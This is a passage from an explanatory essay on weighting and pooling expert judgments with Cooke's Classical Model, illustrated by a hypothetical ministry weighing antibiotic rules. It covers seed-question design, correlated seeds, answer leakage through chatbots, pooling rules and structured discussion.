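The critics and Cooke can both be right, because the cheat's probabilities are correct on average. She arranges for one truth in 20 to fall below her ranges and one in 20 above, so the proportions she states are the ones she expects. Cooke's (2016) proof, in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, also assumes that a member regards the truths as independent draws with the same probabilities on every question, which someone who rigs particular questions does not. So the weights can reward honest averages in the long run without rewarding an honest answer to each question.

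This protection is weaker than the phrase "strictly proper" suggests. It holds only in the long run, and a panel with 10 or 20 seed questions falls far short of that. The proof also treats the cut-off as fixed, whereas organisers usually choose it after seeing everyone's scores. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of choosing the one that gives the best pool. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers to give every expert some weight. Cooke says this doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

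Cooke also argues that ordinary proper scoring rules are the wrong tool for weighting experts. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) conclude that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality" from an example of two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5 per cent on 100 days, 15 per cent on another 100, and so on up to 95 per cent. For the first forecaster, it rains as often as he says it will. For the second, it rains on 1 per cent of the days in every group below 50 per cent, and on 99 per cent of the days in every group above. The Brier score, which is twice the squared penalty described earlier, averages 0.34 for the first forecaster and 0.18 for the second. Lower is better, so the badly calibrated forecaster gets the better score.

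Whether the wrong forecaster won depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance is above 50 per cent will be right on 99 per cent of days with the second forecaster and on 75 per cent with the first. An insurer who takes a forecast of 45 per cent literally and sets her prices by it will do far better with the first. A minister who reads that the rules have a 40 per cent chance of preventing 1,000 deaths is more like the insurer, because she has no long record of similar forecasts from which to learn that 40 per cent really means 1 per cent. This is a good reason to put calibration first, but doing so does not stop a member from gaming the seed questions.

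Neither side's argument covers the target questions, which don't affect a member's weight in the standard version of the method. A variant called *item weights* gives members more weight on questions where their ranges are narrower. A member can then defer to others on subjects she knows less about by widening her range, but she can also gain influence over a target question by pretending to be more certain than she is.

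### What a good score leaves out

The calibration score does not depend on where in a bin the truth falls. For the member whose upper quantile was 1,050, a true count of 1,051 would have the same effect on the score as one of 5,000. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that one of them has four medians that are exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scores 0.39, and the other scores 0.83. A truth equal to the median counts in the bin below the median, so the exact answers leave too many truths in one of the middle bins and too few in the other.

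Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues have proposed a different score, based on how close an expert's central values come to the truth. Cooke reports a similar earlier experiment, in which weighting experts by the accuracy of their medians gave a pool with better medians but worse calibration or informativeness. The choice should depend on whether the ministry wants a single best estimate of deaths for next year's budget, for which closeness matters most, or the chance that the rules avert more than 1,000 deaths, which requires reliable probabilities.

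Other tests of calibration use the truth's position within a bin, but they have to assume how an expert would have spread her probability between the quantiles she stated. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, applied Cooke's score and four alternatives to 530 experts from 49 studies. On Cooke's score, 27 per cent of the experts were above 0.05. On the alternatives, the share ranged from 17 to 62 per cent, depending on the test and the assumed spread. One alternative gave experts higher scores for making their ranges too wide. Because a calibration score depends partly on the test, the organisers should choose one before they see any answers.

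A member can also score well without knowing much. Someone who remembers roughly how many infections there were last year, and allows for the usual changes, may be perfectly calibrated. Her information score will be lower than that of a specialist with narrower, equally reliable ranges, but the difference in weight may be small. In the example, A's ranges are roughly 1.7 times as wide as C's, and A still has more weight. The scores also don't measure what a specialist knows beyond her three numbers, such as which hospital ward a new strain would reach first.

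Finally, the seed questions don't test whether a member can follow an argument. A could predict infection counts very well and be unable to read the adviser's model, while B might be the only person on the panel who has found a mistake in it. B's weight of 0.02 per cent reflects her record with ranges, and it would be foolish to discount her discovery by the same amount. Studies that use the Classical Model record every expert's reasons, including those of experts with no weight, but the formula doesn't use those reasons, so someone at the ministry has to read what B wrote and check whether she is right.

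## Choosing the seed questions

A member's weight comes entirely from her answers to the seed questions, so badly chosen seeds give influence to the wrong people. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, suggest a test. Suppose one expert gives narrow, reliable ranges on the seeds and another is overconfident and far off. If you would still want both to have the same influence on the target questions, the seeds are irrelevant. Organisers who can't find better seeds should settle for a more modest aim, such as a survey of what experts think.

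Seeds should come from the experts' own field, even though almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, are easy to write and check. Colson and Cooke (2018), citing work from 1988, report in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer almanac questions no better than other people do, and that success on them does not predict success in an expert's own subject.

Even a question from the right field can be a poor seed. In an early study of space debris, the organisers wanted forecasts of debris for the next ten years, and as seeds they asked how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as an unsuccessful choice of seeds, because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

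A useful seed question therefore has an answer that an expert doesn't know but can place within a fairly narrow range. It also calls for the same kind of judgment as the target question, in the same format. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues add in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that seeds should ask about future events where possible, and that at least two people who know the field should review them.

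### Where seeds come from

Organisers look for numbers that few people have seen or that will soon exist. Colson and Cooke suggest forthcoming reports, unpublished data and new breakdowns of existing data. They describe a study of the Great Lakes in which researchers asked nine experts 13 seed questions, including how much fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. Two US agencies later published the answers. For a study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues asked what the next monitoring surveys would find, such as how much coral had bleached.

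Some seed questions are about public results that few people would remember exactly. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, asked experts on food-borne disease what effect an earlier review of five studies had found from improving water, sanitation and hygiene together in poor communities. They also asked how many cases of one infection an EU report would show for 2012.

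In the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that Colson and Cooke reviewed, panels answered between 7 and 17 seeds, usually ten. Cooke and Goossens warn against long sessions because experts tire after two hours. Most of the studies they reviewed took one to three months of staff time, partly because someone had to find the seeds. More seeds may not always make the result steadier. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed seeds from 49 studies one at a time. With some ways of weighting the experts, the calibration score of the pooled answers changed less in studies with more seeds, but with others there was no clear trend.

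### Related seeds count for less

The calibration score treats every seed as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the ministry's ten seeds are all about last quarter's resistant infections, one for each region of the country. If a mild winter keeps infections low everywhere, the true values will fall low in every member's ranges. One unexpected event will then make a well-calibrated member look as if she made ten mistakes.

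Real resistance data can behave like this. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier statistical projection of how often *E. coli* bacteria would resist one class of antibiotics in 18 European countries in 2013. Recorded resistance was lower than projected in 17 of the countries, and below the projection's 95 per cent range in 11. The projection had assumed that each country's antibiotic use would stay constant. An expert who gave the same ranges would have scored very badly, perhaps because of one wrong assumption.

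Calleo simulated panels of six experts to measure how much related seeds distort the score. If experts are rejected for scoring below 0.05, about 5 per cent of calibrated experts should be rejected by chance. With the most closely related seeds in the simulation, the share rejected was 14 per cent for 10 seeds, 25 per cent for 20 and 68 per cent for 100. Hardly any panel uses 100 seeds, so the first two figures are more realistic.

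The correction is to count related seeds as fewer than they are. The *design effect* is the factor by which relatedness inflates the chance variation in a calibrated expert's bin counts. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the *effective number of seeds*, which then replaces *N* in the calibration score:

$$C=\Pr\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2N_{\text{eff}}\,I(s;p)\right),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\text{design effect}}.$$

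Expert B scored 0.00014 on 20 seeds. If those seeds carried only as much information as 11 independent ones, her score would be about 0.01, which is 75 times higher but still poor. Software for the Classical Model has long let analysts reduce the effective number of seeds by hand, but without a statistical basis for choosing how much to reduce it. In a study of Dutch dikes, for instance, Cooke and Goossens counted 47 related water-level measurements as 10, the number most often used to compare studies.

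Calleo estimates the reduction from the data. The method labels each seed by quantity, region and period, then checks whether the true values for similar seeds fall in similar parts of an expert's ranges. Three published studies had seeds that Calleo could label this way. In one, on political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region.

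| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The correction did not make any of these panels well calibrated, and its effect on individual experts depended on the assumptions. One expert in the terrorism study originally scored 0.015. Her corrected score was 0.079 under the main assumptions and ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 under others.

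Most published studies don't record such labels. For 45 of them, Calleo instead tested how assumed design effects would change the experts' weights. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 per cent of the total weight in 29 per cent of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44 per cent. Even with a design effect of 2, the expert with the most weight changed in only 9 per cent of studies.

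Writing more seeds of the same kind soon stops helping. If the surprises on any two seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds gives more information than about 15 independent ones. Correcting for this correlation cannot restore the missing information. In the simulations, an expert whose ranges were only 65 per cent as wide as they should have been failed the test 65 per cent of the time on 30 independent seeds, but only 34 per cent of the time on 30 fairly closely related seeds, even with a perfect correction.

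The method also can't fully separate a shared surprise from a bias. If every true value is lower than a member expected, she may habitually guess too high, or the whole field may have had an unusual year. One set of answers can't show which, though data from earlier years could help. The corrected weights also produced slightly worse forecasts than the ordinary ones in most of Calleo's simulated panels, because the uncorrected score penalizes all the experts but penalizes the weakest experts most. The correction makes a score easier to interpret, but a ministry that wants better forecasts would do better to choose seeds that are less closely related.

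### Seeds for the antibiotic rules

The ministry wants to know what its rules would change, so it needs seed questions about the effects of policies as well as levels of infection. The following candidates are invented, but a real ministry could probably find similar ones.

| Seed question | What it tests | Who may know the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many resistant bloodstream infections did hospitals record last quarter? | Forecasting a level | Staff at the register | Says nothing about what a policy changes |
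| By how much did prescriptions for young children fall in one province in the year after its reform? | Predicting what follows a policy | Anyone who has analysed the records | Something else may have caused part of the fall |
| In a finished but unpublished trial, how many more patients returned to the doctor when they had to wait for antibiotics? | Predicting an effect | The trial's staff and reviewers | Few such trials exist at any time |
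| How many sepsis patients will the hospitals now piloting the rapid tests admit next month? | Forecasting a possible harm | Nobody | Numbers are small, so luck matters a lot |

The trial is the best match. Its researchers randomly chose which patients had to wait, so waiting, rather than something like a change in the weather, caused the difference between the groups. The organisers would have to persuade the researchers to share the result in confidence, and nobody who worked on the trial could be allowed to answer the question based on it.

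Past reforms are easier to find but harder to use, because a seed needs a definite answer and analysts may still disagree about how many lives a reform saved. The organisers should ask about something that a register recorded, such as the fall in prescriptions. They should also be wary of using only well-known reforms. Researchers may be keener to write about reforms that worked, and a list taken from the literature would then reward members who are too optimistic about reforms in general.

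The infection count passes most of the tests and is the easiest to get, but ten questions like it would be closely related, and none would test whether a member can predict the effect of a policy. A better set would mix the four kinds and draw on different regions, years and registers. The organisers should record those details for each seed as they write it, so that someone can later estimate the effective number.

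### Whether success on seeds carries over

Performance weights make sense only if people who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets. Researchers have rarely been able to check this, because they consult experts mainly about things that nobody can observe. Colson and Cooke report that the true values of the targets were eventually collected for only two of 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones.

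An investment firm provided one of the rare checks. Its five experts answered 16 seed questions about office rents in large Dutch cities, and the targets were the rents of the firm's own properties. A year later the organisers obtained 15 of those rents. On all 31 questions, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for the equal-weight pool. The result is encouraging, but those scores treat the 15 targets as extra seeds, so the targets also helped to set the weights. The seed and target questions were also very similar, since both were about rents.

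Researchers have more often split the seeds, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 later studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 tries, so some skill carries over from one seed to another. But a random split can put closely related questions on both sides, and Calleo points out that this rewards experts who happened to be right about one shared event. Keeping related seeds on the same side would make the test fairer, but it still would not show that skill carries over from seeds to targets.

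Good calibration also doesn't prove that experts have special knowledge. In a study of the Amsterdam stock exchange, traders predicted each morning's opening prices after the previous day's close. Seeds and targets were the same, and their calibration was excellent, but Cooke and Goossens found that the traders did no better than a simple prediction from historical averages.

In autumn 2016, the study closest to the ministry's problem asked experts in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom to forecast how often various bacteria would resist antibiotics in 2018, 2021 and 2026. Colson and colleagues scored the experts' calibration on ten seed questions from European surveillance data. Only four experts across the four countries scored above 0.05, and none of them was on the Spanish panel. Colson and colleagues called for someone to check the forecasts once the 2018 data arrived. Comparing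 each expert's seed score with her later accuracy would test whether these seed questions had identified the more accurate forecasters.

But even a good result there would not settle the ministry's question, because those experts were forecasting what would happen if hospitals and governments continued their existing efforts, not what a new policy would do. Experts in the Great Lakes study did consider a hypothetical. They estimated, among other things, how large the 2006 fish catch would have been if ocean-going ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. The seed questions could show which experts knew the actual lakes best, but nobody can check their answers to the hypothetical.

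This problem is worse when the proposal is novel. Suppose the past reforms among the seeds all had small effects. A member who expects small effects from every reform will do well, while a colleague who allows for much larger ones will give wider ranges and earn less weight. If the new rules do work through a new mechanism, the ministry will have given the most influence to the member least likely to believe in it. But if the adviser is wrong, as advisers who promise a 30 per cent cut may often be, that member is the one the ministry should listen to. The seeds cannot show which is the case, and adding more ordinary reforms would only favour the same member more strongly.

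Resistance can also change in ways that are not evident from a quiet period. In Italy, the share of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* bacteria that resisted carbapenems, a group of last-line antibiotics, rose from 1.3 per cent in 2009 to 26.7 per cent in 2011. Seed questions based on earlier years would have been of little use for identifying who could foresee that rise.

The organisers could look for seeds that involved something new at the time, such as the first trial of an unfamiliar hygiene measure in hospitals. Such questions would test whether members allow enough for surprises. However, they would be further from the field, and a microbiologist might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to antibiotics. There may also be no expertise in predicting the effect of the rules, since it depends on how thousands of doctors respond. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not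 exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

So the ministry should ask Cooke and Goossens's question separately for each target. Past reforms are probably a fair test of who can predict prescriptions in year two, but they are a much weaker test of who can judge whether a new mechanism will avert 1,000 deaths. For the deaths target, the ministry should rely less on the weights and more on members' reasons.

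### When the answers leak

A seed is useless if members can look up its answer, and AI has made looking it up much easier. The answer may be in a language model's training data, or the model may find it with a web search. A human member can then get it by asking a chatbot, perhaps without feeling that she has cheated.

A member who remembers the answers to all 20 seeds exactly and gives them as her medians gets a calibration score below 0.000001, because exact medians all count in the same bin. She would do far better if she remembered the answers only roughly. Suppose she gives ranges that cover only 1 per cent of the plausible values, and all the true values fall inside, half of them above her medians and half below. Her calibration score is then 0.24 and her information score is 3.8. The product is 0.91, almost as high as expert A's 0.97. On a panel with A and C she would get a third of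 the weight, although she would have no answers to remember for the target questions.

Before chatbots, organisers could mostly rely on supervision. Hald and colleagues had facilitators read the seed questions to each expert by telephone, without sharing the questions in advance, and asked experts not to consult other sources. This took 72 interviews, and a facilitator on the telephone can't see an expert's screen. Meeting in person would be safer, but it costs more and is hard to arrange when experts live far apart.

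Supervising members on the seed questions also creates a mismatch if they may use AI on the target questions. The seeds then measure how well a member judges alone, while her target answers come from her and a chatbot together. The ministry should apply the same rule to both sets of questions. If it bans AI, it has to supervise both sets, and if it allows AI, it can use only seeds whose answers no model could have found.

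For AI models on the panel, the organisers can turn off web search and use figures that first appeared after the models' training ended. They can also put each candidate seed to several models beforehand and drop any that the models answer too precisely. This check will remove some fair questions that a model forecast well. It can also miss a leaked answer, because a model that fails to produce a number when asked one way may produce it when asked another. The same precautions apply when the ministry puts seeds to the AI adviser.

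The safest questions are those whose answers don't exist yet, such as next month's infection count. Waiting for the answers delays the decision, though, and a few weeks or months will tell the ministry more about infection levels than about the effects of policies. Past reforms are closer to what the ministry needs to judge, but a model may well have read about them. The organisers can make those answers harder to find by calculating a new figure from unpublished records, such as the fall in prescriptions for one age group in one province. This takes an analyst's time, and a model that has read the national result will still have an advantage.

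## Combining the panel's judgments

Suppose the ministry asks experts A, B and C for the chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths in year five. A answers 40 per cent, B 99 per cent and C 30 per cent. Their results on the seed questions gave A 53 per cent of the weight, C 47 per cent and B almost none, so the performance-weighted average is about 35 per cent:

$$0.53\times 40+0.0002\times 99+0.47\times 30\approx 35.$$

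If the organisers ignore the seed scores and count everyone equally, the average is 56 per cent. A minister who has promised to adopt the rules if the chance is above 50 per cent would reject them on the first figure and adopt them on the second.

B accounts for the difference. She was so overconfident on the seed questions that nobody should take her 99 per cent at face value, but she may be the only member who has understood how the adviser expects the rules to work. The average would reach 50 per cent if the ministry gave her about 23 per cent of the weight and split the rest between A and C in their present proportions. She gets more than that under equal weights and far less under performance weights. Neither weight depends on whether she is right about the mechanism, because no seed question covered it.

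### Averaging probabilities, ranges and odds

Both figures come from a *linear pool*, which multiplies each member's probability by her weight and adds the results. The same rule combines whole distributions, so the pool's probability for any range of deaths is the weighted average of the members' probabilities for that range. This makes sense if one member has the right distribution and each member's weight is the chance that it is hers.

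Suppose two equally weighted members forecast deaths in year five. One gives a 90 per cent range of 6,000 to 8,000 and the other 9,000 to 11,000, both with bell-shaped uncertainty. The linear pool has two humps, and its 90 per cent range runs from about 6,200 to 10,800. That range may be too wide to help a minister much, but it reflects the members' disagreement.

Many analysts average the quantiles instead, because this requires only the numbers that members wrote down. The two lower ends average 7,500 and the two upper ends 9,500. Each member thought there was only a 21 per cent chance that deaths would fall between those figures, yet in the combined forecast the chance is 90 per cent. The width of the combined range is always the average of the members' widths, so it stays the same however far apart their estimates are. Averaging quantiles suits a panel whose members judge the amount of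 uncertainty correctly and err in different directions, because their errors then cancel. It works badly when members disagree because some have misunderstood the problem.

Real panels seem to have that trouble often. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine of those. Hemming and colleagues compared the methods on eight groups of experts who answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. In the median group, the averaged ranges contained 77 per cent of the true values when they should have contained 90, while the ranges from the equally weighted linear pool contained 85 per cent.

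A third method takes a geometric average. The analyst raises each member's probability density to the power of her weight, multiplies the results and rescales them so that the total probability is 1. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

One attraction is that if all the members learn a new fact and agree on how strongly it counts, the result is the same whether they revise their own probabilities before pooling or revise the pooled probabilities afterwards. A linear pool generally lacks this property.

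However, a geometric average concentrates probability where members agree, and it lets one very certain person dominate. For the two members who disagreed about deaths, it gives the same range of 7,500 to 9,500 as averaging their quantiles. With equal weights, it puts the chance of averting more than 1,000 deaths at 75 per cent. If B had answered 99.9 per cent, the result would have risen to 87 per cent, while the linear pool would hardly have changed. If she had answered 100 per cent, the geometric average would have been 100 per cent too, whatever A and C thought, even though her record shows that her certainty means little.

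The ministry could also take the median answer, which is 40 per cent. The median doesn't depend on how far B's answer is from the others, so it limits the influence of a wild guess, but also of an insight that only one panel member has.

### When members hold different evidence

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose three members start from even odds, and each reads a different, independent study that would by itself justify a probability of 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone who had read all three studies would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 together and get nearly 13 to 1, or 93 per cent. If the members had all read the same study, 70 per cent would be correct.

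*Extremising* means pushing a pooled probability towards 0 or 1 to account for members having evidence that others lack. The organisers have to judge how much the members' evidence overlaps, and they will be overconfident if they underestimate the overlap.

They also need to know what probability the members started from. Suppose past experience suggests that only 20 per cent of reforms avert this many deaths, and three members with separate, favourable evidence each arrive at 40 per cent. Combining their evidence correctly gives 83 per cent. A rule that starts from 50 per cent would treat each 40 per cent as unfavourable evidence and, applied at the same strength, would give 23 per cent.

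Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested 21 pooling rules on forecasts whose outcomes they knew. One dataset contained predictions of whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two came from a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament on world events, and the team could apply only some of the rules to them. An extremised average was among the best rules on most measures in all three datasets, and the plain average was among the worst.

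But the differences were small. On the replication forecasts, for example, average Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers also chose how far to extremise using outcomes they already knew, which a ministry cannot do. Extremising helped because the plain average was on the correct side of 50 per cent for more than 84 per cent of the questions. On questions that most people get wrong, extremising would make the errors worse.

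The table applies these rules to A, B and C, using the strength that Hanea and colleagues chose for the replication forecasts.

| Rule | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 56% | 35% |
| Average of log odds | 75% | 35% |
| Linear pool, then extremised | 68% | 13% |

This kind of extremising never moves a probability across 50 per cent, so the two sets of weights would still give the minister opposite answers, and both answers would look more certain.

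### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Equal weights are a reasonable starting point. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) repeats the usual arguments for them, which are that nobody has to estimate the weights and that individual biases often cancel in a simple average. When analysts estimate weights from little data, errors in the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which combines forecasts from inflation surveys, describes equal weights as hard to outperform in practice.

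Clemen's 2008 comment pointed out a serious flaw in the early evidence for performance weights. Researchers had scored the weighted pool on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Performance weights did better on that kind of test in all but one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but this is weak evidence about new questions because the procedure sets the cut-off to make the pool score well on the seed questions.

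Clemen tried a fairer test on 14 studies. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises her weight in the pool used to answer that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80 per cent chance, the other gives it 20 per cent, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability her forecasts gave to the results. On the full record they have equal weight, and the pool correctly gives heads a 50 per cent chance. If you remove one tail, the first expert gets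 four times the second's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance. If you remove a head instead, the pool gives the missing head a 32 per cent chance.

Colson and Cooke therefore used larger test sets. For each study, they set the weights on about 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Ten questions, for example, can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for testing. They then compared the average product of calibration and information scores, and performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies (p = 0.001). Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

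This answers Clemen's objection, but the advantage comes from narrower ranges. On the test questions in the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information score of the equal-weight pools but only about three-quarters of their calibration score. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 for the performance-weighted pools and 0.54 for the equal-weight pools. Both are respectable, and the gap is tiny compared with the differences between individual experts. But a ministry that cares more about reliable probabilities than narrow ranges might not accept the product of the calibration and information scores as the right measure.

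The tests also support the method in general more than any one set of weights. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which could be split in 560 ways. Eight of the experts received weight in at least one split, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the splits. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate performance weighting but not a specific weighted pool. So the ministry has some reason to use the method, but less reason to trust that C deserves exactly 47 per cent.

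Some of the differences in skill between experts are probably real, although this could suggest that they are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested for luck by shuffling answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, so that each imaginary expert received a random member's answer to each question. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Related seed questions might explain part of the result.

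#### Best estimates

For best estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the median of the performance-weighted pool had a typical error about 37 per cent smaller than the plain average of the experts' medians. They reported this as 58 per cent closer to the truth because the plain average's typical error was 1.58 times as large.

But much of that gain came from pooling whole distributions before taking the median, which can also be done with equal weights. The median of the equal-weight pool was 29 per cent closer than the baseline by the same measure, and its error was about 22 per cent larger than the other pool's. The published version, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), revised the two figures to 65 and 46 per cent, which reduces the gap between the pools to about 13 per cent.

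This comparison also seems to use the same seed questions that set the weights, so Clemen's objection applies again. An analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe, tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. The truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74 per cent of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

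#### Recent tests

In a simulation from October 2026, Calleo used 20 seed questions to set weights for eight experts, then tested the weights on 40 new questions. Weighting experts by their seed results without excluding any reduced a standard penalty for quantile forecasts by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. Excluding experts below the cut-off that gave the pool its best seed score gained little or nothing, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts. For panels of AI models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights were the best balanced option but not the best on every measure.

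Performance weights are therefore a reasonable default if the seeds resemble the target, and the organisers should probably skip the optimised cut-off. They should calculate the equal-weight result every time. If both results fall on the same side of the minister's threshold, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If they fall on opposite sides, as they do here, someone needs to find out which member is responsible and why she disagrees.

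Equal weights would not reliably give a lone expert like B enough influence either. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) models group decisions in which some members are much more competent than others. Under equal weights, the group's chance of being right depends approximately on average competence alone, so having a highly competent minority does not guarantee that the group does well. B's answer moves the ministry's equal-weight average a long way only because the panel has three members. On a panel of 20 whose other members averaged 35 per cent, her answer of 99 per cent would raise the average to 38.

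### Discussion between estimates

Pooling uses B's number but not her reason for it. To use her reason, the members have to talk.

The oldest structured way to combine experts' judgments is the *Delphi method*. Experts answer privately, a facilitator sends everyone the group's anonymous answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. The method was originally designed to produce consensus, and the answers often do converge, but they don't always become more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on sharing the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts communicate only through the facilitator, they may take a long time to discover that they have read a question differently.

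The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets members talk to each other. Members first research the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ and consider why each view might be wrong. Finally, they give a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates with a pooling rule rather than asking the group to agree.

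*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) studied IDEA in the same intelligence forecasting tournament. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, usually in groups of about ten. On average, participants' forecasts became more accurate and their ranges narrower after discussion. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. People who commented more and shared more sources were also more accurate, but the keenest participants may have been better forecasters anyway.

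The extra confidence may be less welcome. The width of a participant's ranges had no clear connection with how active she had been. Hanea and colleagues speculate that people grew more confident from seeing other people's ranges rather than from hearing arguments.

Discussion can also make members' errors more alike, and shared errors don't cancel in an average. If each of *n* members has a typical error of *σ* and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their plain average is

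$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Suppose ten members each have a typical error of 1,000 deaths, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. Their average has a typical error of about 530. If discussion reduces each member's typical error to 800 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the typical error of the average rises to about 590.

Discussion does not necessarily make members' answers more dependent on each other. Hanea and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the tournament data that found about the same dependence before and after discussion. But the tournament's participants had little reason to defer to anyone, whereas a ministry's panel may include a famous professor and two former students who defer to her.

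Pressure to agree makes this danger worse. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of health studies, reports a pilot in which the group's agreed answers contradicted each other. The group's estimate of the median healing time was longer than its estimate of the time for 70 per cent of patients to heal, which is impossible. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to protect members from peer pressure.

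The organisers should therefore collect the first private estimates before members hear each other's views. For the antibiotic proposal, they should also do this before members see the adviser's prediction of 7,000 deaths, which could pull all the estimates in the same direction. Members need to read the rules first, but not the prediction. The organisers can then reveal the prediction with its supporting argument, hold the discussion and collect the second private estimates. If every member moves towards 7,000 and none can explain why, the organisers can see the shift by comparing the two rounds.

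Discussion also lets B influence the result while her weight stays the same. Suppose she explains the mechanism, and A and C check it and raise their estimates to 60 and 55 per cent. The performance-weighted pool rises to about 58 per cent, although B's estimate still has almost no weight. If A and C find a mistake in her reasoning, they can keep their original estimates.

A panel member who fails to persuade the others may still be right. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues found that the median forecast did poorly in their two IDEA datasets, and they suggest that people who keep an unusual estimate after discussion may have good reasons for it. However, pooled forecasts that gave more weight to members who listed more distinct reasons did relatively badly on the Brier score.

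### Knowledge that no average contains

Averaging the panel's answers cannot supply knowledge that no member has. A linear pool, which is a weighted average, always lies between the lowest and highest answers. If ten members all rely on the same four disappointing reforms and answer between 30 and 40 per cent, the pool will fall in that range whatever their weights. Adding fifty members with the same experience would make the figure steadier but add no new information. Extremising can move the result outside the range, but only by assuming that the members hold separate evidence.

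Sometimes each panel member knows only part of what matters. Suppose a pharmacist knows that the drug that doctors will switch to is in short supply, and a hospital doctor knows that patients who miss it for a day often develop sepsis. Neither fact is alarming without the other, so each forecasts few extra admissions, and any average of their forecasts is also low. If they talk for five minutes, they may both forecast hundreds.

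Discussion can't help if only the adviser has found the mechanism and no member can follow its explanation. The members would all judge the rules by how ordinary reforms turn out, so their answers would agree closely, and the ministry could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the adviser is wrong.

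## Scoring judgments that events will not settle

Events will settle at most two of the ministry's five target questions, although all five look like ordinary forecasting questions. If the ministry adopts the new rules, it will learn in year two how far prescriptions have fallen and in year five how many people died. The other three answers depend on what would have happened under the present rules. If the ministry rejects the new rules, it will learn only how many people died under the present ones.

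Even when events do settle a question, the answer will come late. A prize due in five years may not persuade anyone to work hard this month, and forecasters can't learn from mistakes they haven't heard about. Seed questions help identify who judges well, but they give members no reason to put effort into the target questions.

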